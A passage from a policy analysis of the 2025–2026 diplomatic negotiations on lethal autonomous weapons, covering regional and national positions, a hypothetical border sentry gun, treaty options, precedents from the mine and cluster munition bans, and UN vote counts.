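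The governments on the other side mostly object to new bans in general. Russia rejects all additional prohibitions and says autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. The draft articles contain no special rule on targeting people, and Article 3 would let commanders use an autonomous weapon to deny enemy forces access to an area that is itself a military objective. Soldiers who are still fighting are lawful targets, and IHL already protects those who surrender. The legal argument against the ban is that states should therefore enforce that protection instead of banning weapons whose use might sometimes violate it.

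Border defence probably matters as much as the legal argument. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all left the anti-personnel mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. All four sponsor the American-led articles, as do the United States and South Korea, which never joined the mine treaty. Six of the eleven sponsors are outside that treaty, while all ten states that wanted the ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons in 2021 are parties to it. The match is imperfect, since the other five sponsors (Australia, Britain, Canada, Czechia and Japan) are also parties. But a government that wants to keep mines on its border is unlikely to give up an autonomous gun that does the same job and that a soldier can switch off.

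### A sentry gun at a closed border

In a hypothetical war, a fenced strip 600 metres wide separates the two countries. Signs in both languages warn people to keep out, and nobody lives there. A gun on a tower fires at any human shape between the fences, while a supervisor in a bunker watches on a screen and can switch the gun off. South Korea tested guns of this kind on its border with North Korea in the 2000s, though officials said soldiers would decide whether to fire.

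The ICRC's proposal would ban this gun. The American-led articles might allow it, because a strip of land can be a military objective and the commander wants to deny it to the enemy. Article 3 requires such a weapon to be reliable enough either to direct force at military targets or to keep that force within the permitted location. The gun could meet the second condition by never firing outside the fences, even if it could not tell a soldier from a farmer. Article 4 would still require the commander to estimate the harm to civilians. The articles do not mention surrendering or wounded soldiers, but other rules of IHL protect them.

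France and Germany would probably regulate the gun, because officers command it. It does not count as unacceptable under China's criteria, because someone can switch it off. Its status under the cross-regional draft depends on whether the supervisor has meaningful control. A supervisor watching twelve screens does not have meaningful control if the gun fires two seconds after it detects someone.

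People who cross a closed border are not always attackers. In 2012 a North Korean soldier climbed the fences and reached a South Korean barracks to defect. Suppose that 20 people enter the strip in a quiet year: 18 deserters, smugglers and lost farmers, and two armed infiltrators. Suppose also that, with better software, the gun holds fire on 95 per cent of the harmless people and shoots 95 per cent of the infiltrators. On average it would shoot 0.9 harmless people and 1.9 infiltrators a year, so about a third of the people it shot would be harmless. If 1,000 soldiers attacked across the strip and the same 18 people were there, about one in a thousand of the people it shot would be harmless. That figure leaves out soldiers who would surrender or fall wounded during the attack, whom the ICRC worries about most.

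The usual military argument for autonomy, that people react too slowly, is also weak in the quiet year. A Phalanx crew has seconds to stop a missile, but a soldier with equipment needs two minutes or more to cross 600 metres of rough ground, which gives an operator time to look at the screen, call out a warning and decide whether to fire. If a person has to approve each shot, the gun is no longer an autonomous weapon, so even the ICRC's proposed ban would not apply. The army would lose little by requiring approval unless hundreds of attackers came at once and the operators could not keep up, which is the situation that worries Poland and the Baltic states.

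A narrower ban could try to allow for that situation, for example by letting the gun fire without approval only during a declared assault. Somebody would then have to decide when an assault had begun, and the gun would still have to detect surrender during it. An army might also program the gun to detect rifles instead of people and argue that its target profile represents an object. The ICRC could answer that a rifle moving across a field at walking pace shows the presence of a person, but its proposed wording does not settle whether such a profile represents a person or an object.

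## Positions of regional bodies and groups of states

Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Czechia sponsor the American-led draft articles, which would create no new obligations. All five also belong to the European Union, which supports prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. They can hold both positions because the EU's statements do not specify which weapons it would prohibit. Many regional positions are similarly unspecific, usually on points where the members disagree.

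### The European Union

In a working paper of November 2025, the European Union (2025) and eight neighbouring states, including Norway and Ukraine, wrote that "context-appropriate human judgment and control must be retained" over LAWS. They based this on compliance with international law, particularly IHL, and on "relevant ethical considerations". They supported the two-tier approach and expected the CCW to produce concrete results by the end of 2026, but did not ask for a treaty. EU statements to the General Assembly's disarmament committee have taken much the same position.

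The paper is not binding. EU governments decide foreign policy unanimously, so a common paper contains only what the most reluctant member will accept, and other members often add to it in their own statements. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 preparatory meeting, Austria fully aligned itself with the EU's statement and then called a negotiating mandate "a legal, ethical, and moral imperative". Germany also aligned itself with the statement but said only that it looked forward to moving on in a spirit of consensus.

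Most EU members have now gone further than the 2025 paper. On 31 August 2026 Brazil read out a joint statement that called the June rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument within the CCW. Ireland later said it and Norway had helped coordinate the statement. The United Nations transcript lists 16 of the EU's 27 members among the supporters, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. It omits the five that sponsor the American-led articles. It also omits the Netherlands, but a Dutch ambassador was chairing the talks. The final version had 47 supporters, six more than Brazil read out, so the number of EU supporters may be slightly higher.

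The European Parliament has asked for much more than the governments of the member states have. In September 2018 it voted by 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, for a resolution urging the EU to work towards negotiating a legally binding ban on weapons that lack meaningful human control over the selection and attack of individual targets. In January 2021 it added that a human must always make the decision to select a target and take lethal action. A crew using a radar-hunting munition whose software chooses which radar to strike could not meet that standard. These resolutions do not bind the member states, since Parliament has little power over foreign policy.

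Parliament has more influence over EU spending, where it helped write a binding rule. The 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which has nearly €8 billion for joint research and development, denies funding to lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selection and engagement decisions in strikes against humans. Parliament and the member governments adopted the regulation together as industrial policy, under a procedure that gives no single government a veto. This probably helps explain why the EU accepted the phrase "meaningful human control" in its law but not in its diplomacy.

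The rule would bar EU money for a sentry gun that left its supervisor no chance to intervene, but probably not for the radar hunter, because it strikes vehicles. It requires only that human control be possible, not that an army exercise it. A member state can still develop an excluded weapon with its own money.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but Article 2 exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The preamble explains that member states are responsible for national security and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The EU thus left human control over autonomous weapons to the talks in Geneva, where it is an observer and where Russia has tried to limit what observers may say.

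The word "exclusively" is relevant to the ICRC's concern about police use. If a police force later used an army's sentry gun, the Act could apply, because under its preamble military systems used for law enforcement fall within its scope. A government could still argue that guarding the border was a matter of national security.

### The Council of Europe and NATO

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 members, separate from the EU. Its convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on the technology. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence" because the Council's founding statute of 1949 puts them outside its remit. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of national parliamentarians and cannot bind governments, argued in January 2023 that both international humanitarian law and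 human rights law require human control over autonomous weapons.

In October 2021, NATO defence ministers adopted six principles for the responsible use of military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. The ministers committed the allies to develop and use AI in line with national and international law, including IHL and human rights law where these apply. The commitment is political and covers all military AI, from logistics software to weapons.

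The principles do not use the phrase "human control". The governability principle requires systems to allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and for steps such as disengagement or deactivation when they behave in unintended ways. The responsibility principle requires allies to apply "appropriate levels of judgment and care", wording that the US Defense Department had adopted for its own forces the year before. The United States proposed very similar wording in Geneva in March 2026, and many delegations rejected it as too weak.

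The 2026 consensus report omits explainability, traceability and reliability, which are all NATO principles. As NATO members, the United States and Türkiye had already accepted them as alliance policy. This suggests that any ally that opposed the terms in Geneva was worried less about the engineering than about the terms acquiring legal force, though it does not show which states opposed them. An alliance can instruct its engineers to build record-keeping into a munition without implying that a munition lacking it is illegal.

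NATO members disagree about a treaty as widely as any group in the debate. Türkiye told the Group on 4 September that the Group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument (United Nations transcript). JURIST described Belgium as one of seven states leading the campaign for a binding protocol in November, alongside Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Eighteen of NATO's 32 members were on the list of supporters that Brazil read out in August. Norway told the preparatory meeting that a binding instrument should be an aim of the negotiations, though it also wanted them to produce practical guidelines (United Nations transcript).

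### Africa

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights monitors the African Charter, a human rights treaty that nearly every African state has joined. It was discussing autonomous weapons well before most regional bodies, and said in a 2015 general comment on the right to life that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force should be subject to meaningful human control. The Commission thus based its call for human control on the right to life, whereas most governments at the Geneva talks base theirs on the rules on attack.

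In a resolution of February 2021, the Commission extended the idea to AI in general. It called on states to maintain meaningful human control over all AI, robotics and other new technologies with far-reaching consequences for people, and wanted this "emerging norm" codified as a human rights principle. It also decided to study the subject. Neither text is itself binding, but both give the Commission's interpretation of a binding treaty. A person who alleged an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon could cite them in a complaint to the Commission.

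In April 2024 Sierra Leone hosted a conference of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) in Freetown, where the participating governments adopted a communiqué calling for negotiations on a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. They cited IHL, human rights, ethics and regional security. The communiqué is a political commitment. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025. Mali was already at odds with the communiqué's aims, having voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons four months before the conference.

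The most widely shared African position is that of the African parties to the CCW. According to Automated Decision Research, their statement to the Group in March 2026 supported a legally binding instrument. Algeria spoke for them again on 31 August. According to the United Nations transcript, it called the draft a sufficient foundation for negotiations on "an instrument", without the words "legally binding". The omission may only reflect the Group's mandate, which left the nature of the instrument open.

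Algeria said in its statement that human judgement should precede and inform control, so that decisions on force remain subject to "meaningful human involvement", and asked for measures to put this into effect in design, development and use. The final report put control before judgement and, according to Human Rights Watch, dropped the references to design and development, but the African states joined the consensus.

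The statement also asked that the measures not constrain the lawful development, acquisition and use of technologies that states need for legitimate defence. India makes a similar request. This suggests that African governments do not simply oppose these weapons. Several of them buy armed drones from Türkiye and China for use against insurgents, and they seem to want rules that restrain more powerful armies without preventing their own purchases.

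South Africa aligned itself with Algeria's statement. A week later it asked for a clear negotiating mandate and warned against moving the talks out of the CCW. Algeria did not speak for Egypt, which has not ratified the CCW. None of these texts is a decision by all African governments.

The African statement of March probably added many states to the count of supporters. At the end of 2025, Automated Decision Research counted 46 states in favour of negotiating on the draft. It added 26 in March, when the African parties spoke as a group, and the update to Brazil's statement led to four more, bringing the total to 76. The organisation counts a government if a group statement covers it, even if its own diplomats have never mentioned the subject. Mali is a party to the CCW, so the total presumably includes it, despite its earlier vote.

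### Latin America and the Caribbean

In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted the first regional conference on autonomous weapons, in Belén. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states endorsed its communiqué, which calls on states to urgently negotiate a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. The instrument is meant to preserve meaningful human control and ensure compliance with ethical perspectives and international law, including international humanitarian law and human rights law. The communiqué commits these states to work for a treaty but does not limit the weapons they may buy in the meantime.

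A month later the heads of state and government of the Ibero-American countries met in Santo Domingo and made a similar call. The group includes Spain and Portugal, so two members of both the EU and NATO have endorsed a regional text in favour of a treaty.

The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) followed in September 2023 with a declaration adopted at a conference in Port of Spain. Its members likewise supported a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, and stressed meaningful human control over the use of force. The declaration itself is political and not legally binding. Several CARICOM states, including the host, Trinidad and Tobago, are not parties to the CCW and so have no say in the consensus in Geneva, but the declaration allowed them to state their position.

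Argentina is the clearest case of a signatory that has since moved away. It endorsed the Belén communiqué and co-sponsored the cross-regional Draft Protocol VI, but Javier Milei took office in December 2023 and sought closer ties with Washington. In 2024, Argentina sent a more cautious reply to the UN Secretary-General. It was also missing from the list of supporters that Brazil read out in August 2026. That absence alone is weak evidence of a shift, because Colombia and Cuba were also missing and both asked for negotiations the following week.

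Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Colombia and Cuba pressed for a negotiating mandate in September. Peru was more guarded, asking for a mandate bold enough to allow progress but balanced enough to win broad support. The region's common position, which dates from a 2023 conference, therefore still has strong support, although no later text shows whether all the signatories would endorse it again.

### Asia, the Arab world and the Non-Aligned Movement

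Asia has no common position, and no organisation that could adopt one for the whole continent. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) comes closest, though only for its own region. In February 2025 its defence ministers adopted a joint statement in Penang on cooperation over AI in defence. The statement deals mainly with sharing knowledge, building expertise and using the technology responsibly. It sets no standard of human control for weapons and does not call for a treaty.

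ASEAN's members could hardly have agreed on a common position. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Singapore called a binding instrument the "gold standard" but said that a premature one would not deserve the name. It argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and using these weapons stayed out. The Philippines supported a negotiating mandate and said that great military powers should not dominate a discussion that concerns everyone (United Nations transcript). The week before, Thailand, an observer at the CCW, had associated itself with Brazil's statement.

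Singapore's argument is strong if a treaty is meant to change the largest armies' behaviour soon, but weaker if it is meant to set a standard that later governments, courts and arms buyers can use. The ban on anti-personnel mines had some influence as a standard on states that never joined it, although the recent withdrawals show that such standards can be fragile.

In December 2023 the Philippines hosted a meeting in Manila on Indo-Pacific perspectives on autonomous weapons. The Philippines favours a treaty, as do the hosts of the meetings in Belén, Port of Spain and Freetown. But the Manila meeting produced a chair's summary instead of an agreed communiqué, so the outcome did not commit any of the governments that attended.

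The rest of Asia is also divided. Pakistan supported Brazil's statement, and Sri Lanka wants a ban on systems that operate outside human control or that target people. India asked in September for more time to deliberate because, it said, states "inhabit different security realities", and it opposed any parallel set of rules. Japan wanted rules that all 128 parties to the CCW could agree on, a condition that in practice gives the United States, Russia and China a veto. China and South Korea both want to keep the talks in the CCW, but of the two, only South Korea sponsors the American-led articles.

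The Arab Group, a caucus of Arab states at the UN, has produced no counterpart to the Belén or Freetown communiqué. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024) lists Iraq as speaking for the Group that November, but its members' statements differ widely. Palestine told the preparatory meeting that states must prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, as well as all those designed or used to target human beings, and regulate the rest (United Nations transcript). The United Arab Emirates has worried that references to ethics could later become new legal obligations.

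The Non-Aligned Movement brings together about 120 states that belong to no major power bloc. In 2018 Venezuela submitted a paper to the Group of Governmental Experts on behalf of the Movement's members in the CCW, calling for a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. At the Movement's summit in Kampala in January 2024, heads of state and government again agreed on the urgent need to pursue one, citing humanitarian, legal, ethical and security concerns. Such summit documents express a shared political position but create no legal duties.

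India opposes starting treaty negotiations now, although it is a founding member of the Non-Aligned Movement. Singapore and Belarus are also members, and Belarus voted with Russia against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. The Movement also has trouble acting together. It had the right to nominate the president of the 2026 review conference but could not present a candidate, so the Western group nominated a Swiss ambassador.

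Group statements overlap, so they are poor evidence of how many governments hold a view independently. The African Group (2026) began its April 2026 statement to the UN Disarmament Commission by aligning itself with the Non-Aligned Movement. Algeria belongs to the African Group, the Arab Group and the Movement, so three group statements may each express its position.

### Why some regions call for a treaty

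The table compares the main texts.

| Text | Human role | Legal ground | Effect on members | Calls for a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU working paper, 2025 | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | International law, especially IHL, and ethics | None | No |
| European Defence Fund regulation, 2021 | Possibility of meaningful human control in strikes on people | EU law | No EU money for excluded weapons | No |
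| NATO principles, 2021 | Appropriate human-machine interaction, judgement and care | National and international law | Political commitment | No |
| African Commission resolution, 2021 | Meaningful human control | African Charter | Authoritative but not binding | No, but wants the norm codified |
| Freetown communiqué, 2024 | Human control, through prohibitions and regulations | IHL, human rights, ethics | Political commitment | Yes |
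| Algeria for the African CCW parties, August 2026 | Human judgement preceding control | International law, especially IHL | None | Negotiations on an instrument |
| Belén communiqué, 2023 | Meaningful human control | IHL, human rights, ethics | Political commitment | Yes |
| CARICOM declaration, 2023 | Meaningful human control | International law and ethics | Political commitment | Yes |
| ASEAN defence ministers, 2025 | No standard for weapons | International law in general | Political commitment | No |

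The difference may partly reflect the fact that few African and Latin American countries make advanced autonomous weapons, so a treaty would restrict them far less than it would restrict others. But Brazil, which has a large arms industry, leads the campaign for negotiations. Pakistan builds armed drones and also wants a treaty. South African companies make military drones, and the country's government asked for a negotiating mandate. Laos, Cambodia and Brunei produce hardly any such weapons, yet ASEAN, their regional bloc, has not called for a treaty.

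Some countries may be more concerned about having these weapons used against them than about making them. A March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint listed Sudan with Ukraine and Gaza among the conflicts in which armies have used AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons. Palestine told the preparatory meeting that companies and armies develop and test such technologies mainly on people in the Global South, then market them as battle-tested. This helps to explain Palestine's position, but Ukraine also faces these weapons every day and has not joined the call for negotiations. A state that depends on its own drones to survive has reason to fear limits on them, even if it also fears the enemy's weapons.

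Human rights institutions look like a more promising explanation, but only a partial one. Africa and the Americas both have commissions and courts that hear complaints against governments, while ASEAN's human rights commission cannot. But Europe has the most powerful regional human rights court, and neither the EU's governments nor NATO has called for a treaty. Trinidad and Tobago withdrew from the American Convention on Human Rights in the late 1990s and still hosted the conference that produced the CARICOM declaration. The institutions seem to influence how governments argue more than what they conclude. The African Commission starts from the right to life because its job is to interpret a human rights treaty, while delegates at a meeting of defence ministers naturally start elsewhere.

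NATO is silent partly because it decides by consensus and the United States opposes a binding instrument, so the alliance could not call for one even if the other 31 members wanted to. But alliance with the United States does not determine each state's own position, as Belgium, Norway and the other NATO members on Brazil's list show. The Philippines and Thailand are also US treaty allies. Russia and India, which are not US treaty allies, oppose new binding rules.

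Fear of Russia only partly explains the division among European governments. Poland and the Baltic states border Russia, left the mine treaty and sponsor the American-led articles. Finland, which shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, also left the mine treaty out of fear of Russia, in January 2026, but it supported Brazil's statement. The Finnish government evidently thinks it can defend the border while negotiating on autonomous weapons. It has less to fear from the negotiations than from the mine treaty, because it can still argue over their content.

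The participants and the purpose of each text together provide a better explanation. The hosts in Belén, Port of Spain and Freetown already wanted a treaty, organised the conferences to build support for one and invited neighbours that had little reason to object. The Philippines attempted the same in Manila, but its region includes several sceptical states, and the meeting produced no agreed text. NATO's ministers were writing instructions for their own armed forces, and ASEAN's were arranging cooperation among theirs. Neither group set out to take a position on a treaty, so the absence of a call for one is weak evidence that the members oppose it.

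The Non-Aligned Movement, whose members include India and Belarus, has called for a treaty since 2018. This is hard to explain by consensus alone, because larger groups should find it harder to agree. If every member had an independent 5 per cent chance of blocking a sentence, a group of 32, the size of NATO, would fail to agree on it about four times in five, and a group of 120, roughly the size of the Movement, would fail almost every time. The Movement's members probably agreed because its summit documents run to hundreds of pages and have no effect on any army, so a government that dislikes one paragraph can let it pass. NATO's principles affect what allies build and buy, so its members have more reason to argue over each word.

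Argentina's change of government offers a rough test of whether Latin America's common position depends mainly on which states take part in the negotiations. The region's arms industries, courts and alliances are much the same as they were in 2023, but Argentina, one of the larger participants, now wants to protect its freedom to acquire autonomous weapons. If participation matters most, a second Belén conference that needed Argentina's agreement would produce a weaker communiqué than the first.

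## Treaty, declaration or existing law: the form of new rules and who should write them

The choice of forum largely determines which legal forms are possible. Decisions in the CCW need consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a protocol there, but neither can stop other governments from writing a treaty elsewhere. Neither would have to join that treaty, though, and both are among the main developers of the weapons it would cover. Governments that want new rules therefore have to decide how much content they would give up to keep both countries in the negotiations.

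### The forms on offer

Before the preparatory meeting of September 2026, Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore circulated a working paper on the next steps within the CCW. Belgium wants negotiations on a binding protocol, while Singapore thinks a binding instrument could be premature. According to the United Nations transcript, delegates said the paper contained a wide range of options. At one end of the range, states would only continue the Group of Governmental Experts' existing mandate, which Brazil said it would not accept. Panama wanted to explore another option, the Article 8 route to a negotiating conference.

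A binding protocol would be the strongest form available in the CCW. It would enter into force six months after 20 states had consented to it, so it could legally take effect without the large producers. Each party would have to make its weapons and orders comply, and would have to give a year's notice before leaving. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve the protocol, which is very difficult for any arms treaty to achieve.

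Switzerland told the meeting that its objective was still a legally binding instrument, but that it would consider combining legally and politically binding elements. Norway wants practical guidelines alongside a binding instrument. The CCW's 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war already combines binding and voluntary measures. It obliges parties to deal with unexploded munitions after a conflict, and its technical annex recommends voluntary practices for making and storing munitions so that fewer of them fail. A protocol on autonomous weapons could similarly ban those whose effects nobody can foresee, and leave test methods to an annex that experts could revise.

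A political declaration needs no ratification, and governments can endorse it within weeks. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but not China, Russia or India. It covers all military AI. Endorsing states say they will conduct legal reviews of weapons, test them, train their users, let defence personnel audit how systems were built, and keep the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration places military AI within a responsible human chain of command but sets no standard of control over an individual attack, so an army could comply fully and still send the radar-hunting munition over 100 square kilometres of farmland.

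Like NATO's principles, the declaration includes measures similar to some that negotiators removed from the Geneva report. Its auditing provision, for example, is close to the traceability measure they removed. The declaration's weakness is that a new government can drop it as quickly as the old one endorsed it.

Exchanges of national practice would require even less of states. India wanted the Group to be a place where states discuss how they apply the agreed elements at home. The United States proposed voluntary exchanges on how states implement IHL, and argued that these would build confidence and inform an instrument. States could learn, for instance, how often armies review a weapon again after changing its software, though a government with something to hide could stay silent.

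The remaining option is a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, either at a conference convened by the UN General Assembly or among governments that already agree. The participating governments could adopt the text by vote.

### The case for negotiating now

Sixteen states, including Austria, Brazil, Germany, Ireland and South Africa, said through Switzerland (2021) that the outcome of that year's expert talks had "disappointed us deeply". Five years later, most of their arguments for negotiating concern what further discussion could achieve.

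Austria told the September meeting that another deliberative mandate would not solve any of the issues still open after the Group's last week. Norway noted that the old mandate had asked for elements *of an instrument*. It argued that since the Group has produced the elements, states should negotiate the instrument next and can settle the open points as they do so. The ICRC's delegate was blunter, describing the mandate as finished in a dozen different words, from "concluded" to "discharged", to stop anyone from proposing to renew it.

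Mexico and Brazil pointed to the speed of the technology, and Ireland to the growing use of these weapons on the battlefield. New Zealand said a binding instrument would create common obligations and last longer than the alternatives. South Africa said rising military spending and geopolitical tension were reasons to negotiate rather than retreat from negotiation. Panama said that without a negotiating mandate, the Group should meet for at most five days, because there was little value in repeating the discussions of the past decade.

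Norway's argument is logical, but the mandate was deliberately worded to leave the nature of the instrument open, so finishing the elements does not oblige anyone to write a treaty. Events in September 2026 weaken Austria's argument. Delegations removed traceability and the limits on changing a mission from a report that created no legal obligations, and they would presumably fight harder over a protocol. But a government that refuses to negotiate never has to say which binding rules it could accept, and Russia has not said which it could accept in ten years of discussion.

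### The case for keeping the producers, and the case against a treaty

Singapore, Japan and South Korea do not reject new rules. Their main concern is that the rules should cover the states that build these weapons, and Singapore's doubts about a premature treaty reflect this. Japan also wants norms that balance humanitarian and security considerations, and South Korea warned that efforts in different forums would undermine one another.

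Britain similarly asks for a way forward that preserves the consensus of September. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* criticised Britain for repeatedly calling the CCW the best forum while staying out of a 2025 statement in favour of negotiating there. According to the group, Britain had also helped lead a joint statement in New York that May, meant to keep the subject in Geneva. Article 36 campaigns for a treaty, but its complaint seems fair, because a government that opposes talks elsewhere and does not support negotiations in the CCW offers treaty supporters no forum for negotiating one.

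France said in September that the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that it was ready to work towards any mandate that could win consensus. This was reasonable diplomacy but a poor bargaining position, because France told opponents two months in advance that it would settle for less.

The United States asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions each year, and subgroups on particular legal or technical issues. Some of this is sensible whatever legal form the rules take, because thirty days of meetings in three years is not much for a text this technical. Norway also suggested separate meetings of subject experts. But the same requests can delay a treaty, and the American proposals in November suggest that delay was at least part of the purpose.

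Russia said more plainly that it wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion. It called work in any other forum counterproductive and repeated its view that existing law is enough. Israel stressed that the September report did not prejudge the nature of any instrument, and said that states should read it that way. India asked for more time, and Türkiye objected to any step towards a treaty.

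China, which belongs to neither camp, has said for years that it could support a binding instrument when conditions are ripe, provided states agree on which weapons it would cover. Its own definition of an unacceptable weapon covers almost nothing in existence, so those conditions matter more than its stated support. In September it asked only that the review conference reach a mutually acceptable mandate by consensus. Russia and the United States publicly opposed a treaty, but this request let China avoid doing so.

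### What the mine and cluster munition treaties suggest

Governments faced the same choice over landmines. In May 1996 the CCW parties strengthened their protocol on these weapons by consensus. It still allowed anti-personnel mines that were detectable and either lay in marked, guarded areas or destroyed themselves after a time. States could also postpone some of the requirements for nine years. Canada and others found this inadequate and negotiated a complete ban outside the CCW, which they concluded in 1997. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan joined the weaker protocol but not the ban.

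Under the ban, member states have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, although clearance programmes and the end of several wars also contributed. Trade in these mines nearly stopped, even among states outside the treaty. But casualties later rose, to more than 6,000 in 2024. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine, the United States agreed to send some to Ukraine in 2024, and five European parties have since left the treaty.

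The weak protocol also had some effect. China says it destroyed about two million old mines that did not meet the protocol's 1996 requirements, which the ban could not have made it do.

Cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area, are the other case. Like-minded states banned them in a 2008 treaty, which had 112 parties in 2026, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026). The parties have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. Although the United States never joined, its last manufacturer stopped production in 2016, citing weak demand and the political environment. In 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions from its stocks to Ukraine. Brazil, now a leader of the campaign for rules on autonomous weapons, has not joined the treaty either.

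In 2011 the CCW parties also considered a weaker protocol, backed by the United States, that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states, most of them committed to the 2008 ban, refused it because they thought it would make the remaining munitions look legitimate. They kept the ban's standard intact, but the large producers outside the ban still had no specific limit on cluster munitions.

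Suppose that the states willing to join a strong treaty carry out 10 per cent of all autonomous attacks, and that the treaty prevents 80 per cent of their unlawful ones. If the same share of every state's autonomous attacks is unlawful, the treaty prevents 8 per cent of unlawful autonomous attacks worldwide. A weak text that covers every state does better if it prevents more than 8 per cent, but one that only restates existing law might not prevent even that many. This rough calculation leaves out the strong treaty's influence on states that do not join. The treaties on mines and cluster munitions did influence such states, until those states or their allies felt threatened.

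That influence may well be weaker for autonomous weapons. A landmine is easy to recognise in a photograph, but a drone looks the same whether software or a person chose the target. Most large armies could also do without anti-personnel mines, while several of them expect autonomy to be central to future wars. Singapore's worry is therefore more justified for autonomous weapons than it would have been for mines in 1997.

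But the mine case also shows that governments need not choose between a weak protocol and a ban. Both exist, and the ban came only 19 months after the protocol. A weak CCW text on autonomous weapons would hurt the chances of a treaty mainly if its supporters spent years waiting for that text.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has taken up autonomous weapons every year since 2023. It votes on each resolution twice, first in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, and then in plenary. Totals from the two stages differ, partly because some delegations miss one of the two votes, so comparisons between years should use the same stage.

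In November 2023 the committee approved the first resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it. The plenary vote that December was 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, as Niger switched to abstaining. China, Israel and Türkiye abstained both times. India and Russia said they opposed the resolution mainly because the subject belonged in the CCW and a second process would duplicate or undermine it. The resolution only asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and report on them. Switzerland (2024), one of its lead sponsors, welcomed the strong support for it.

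The 2024 resolution passed in committee by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, and in plenary by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, and India abstained this time. The resolution led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025. The Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* contains the remarks the Group's Chair made there about the work in Geneva.

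In 2025 the committee vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the first two resolutions, voted against this one, as did Israel, Belarus, North Korea and Russia. The plenary vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Burundi joined the opponents, and China and Türkiye again abstained. Stop Killer Robots called the text a "modest approach" and regretted that it did not provide for further consultations. The text's mention of future negotiations may have contributed to the US switch, but the change of government in January 2025 probably explains more of it.

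On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for that year's resolution (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The committee totals for the four years are 164, 161, 156 and 163. Differences this small can come from attendance alone, so the rise in 2026 is weak evidence that support has grown. The change in which states vote no is more informative. Since 2023, India has stopped voting no and the United States has started.

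### What the counts of supporters measure

Campaigners, journalists and diplomats quote many figures for the size of the majority. They measure different acts.

| Figure | What a state did to be included | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | Joined a statement calling the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiations | September 2025 |
| 47 | Joined the updated version of that statement | August–September 2026 |
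| 76, or "over 70" | Supported negotiations based on the draft elements, alone or through a group | By 4 September 2026 |
| 98 | Supported a binding instrument or was open to negotiating one | Middle of the November 2026 conference |
| 130 | Voiced general support for a binding instrument at any time | Since monitoring began |
| 163 | Voted for a General Assembly resolution | 29 October 2026 |

Adding these figures would count most of the supporters several times. France, for example, joined the 2025 statement and its update, so it is in the first three rows. The rows also draw on different groups of states, because many UN members are not CCW parties. Three of the 42 states in the first row (Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand) were CCW observers, so only 39 had a say in the consensus. Of the 76 states, 70 were CCW parties, according to Automated Decision Research.

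A yes vote in the Assembly is weak evidence that a state supports a treaty, since the United States voted yes twice while opposing one. The 76 states come closer to supporting negotiations, but some of them have never explicitly backed a binding instrument. They also endorsed drafts from between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the deletions of the final week, so the figure doesn't show that 76 states endorsed the report the Group adopted.

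The meaning of the 98 figure changed as people repeated it. The Stop Killer Robots headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, describes all of them as supporters. JURIST described the same states as "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument, which is a looser test. A Swiss news report reprinted by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, then said that nearly 100 countries favoured negotiations on a binding *ban* on fully autonomous weapons, although many of those governments want to regulate most autonomous weapons and ban only some. The earlier figure of 130 accumulates statements made over many years, so the difference between it and 98 does not show that support fell by 32.

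Automated Decision Research found that, of the 26 countries that spoke most often in the Group's formal discussions in March 2026, thirteen supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. Support in this group was therefore 50%, compared with about two-thirds of all UN members on the broadest count. Any one of the eight can block a decision, so the smaller sample is probably the better guide to what the CCW will do.

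### The review conference of November 2026

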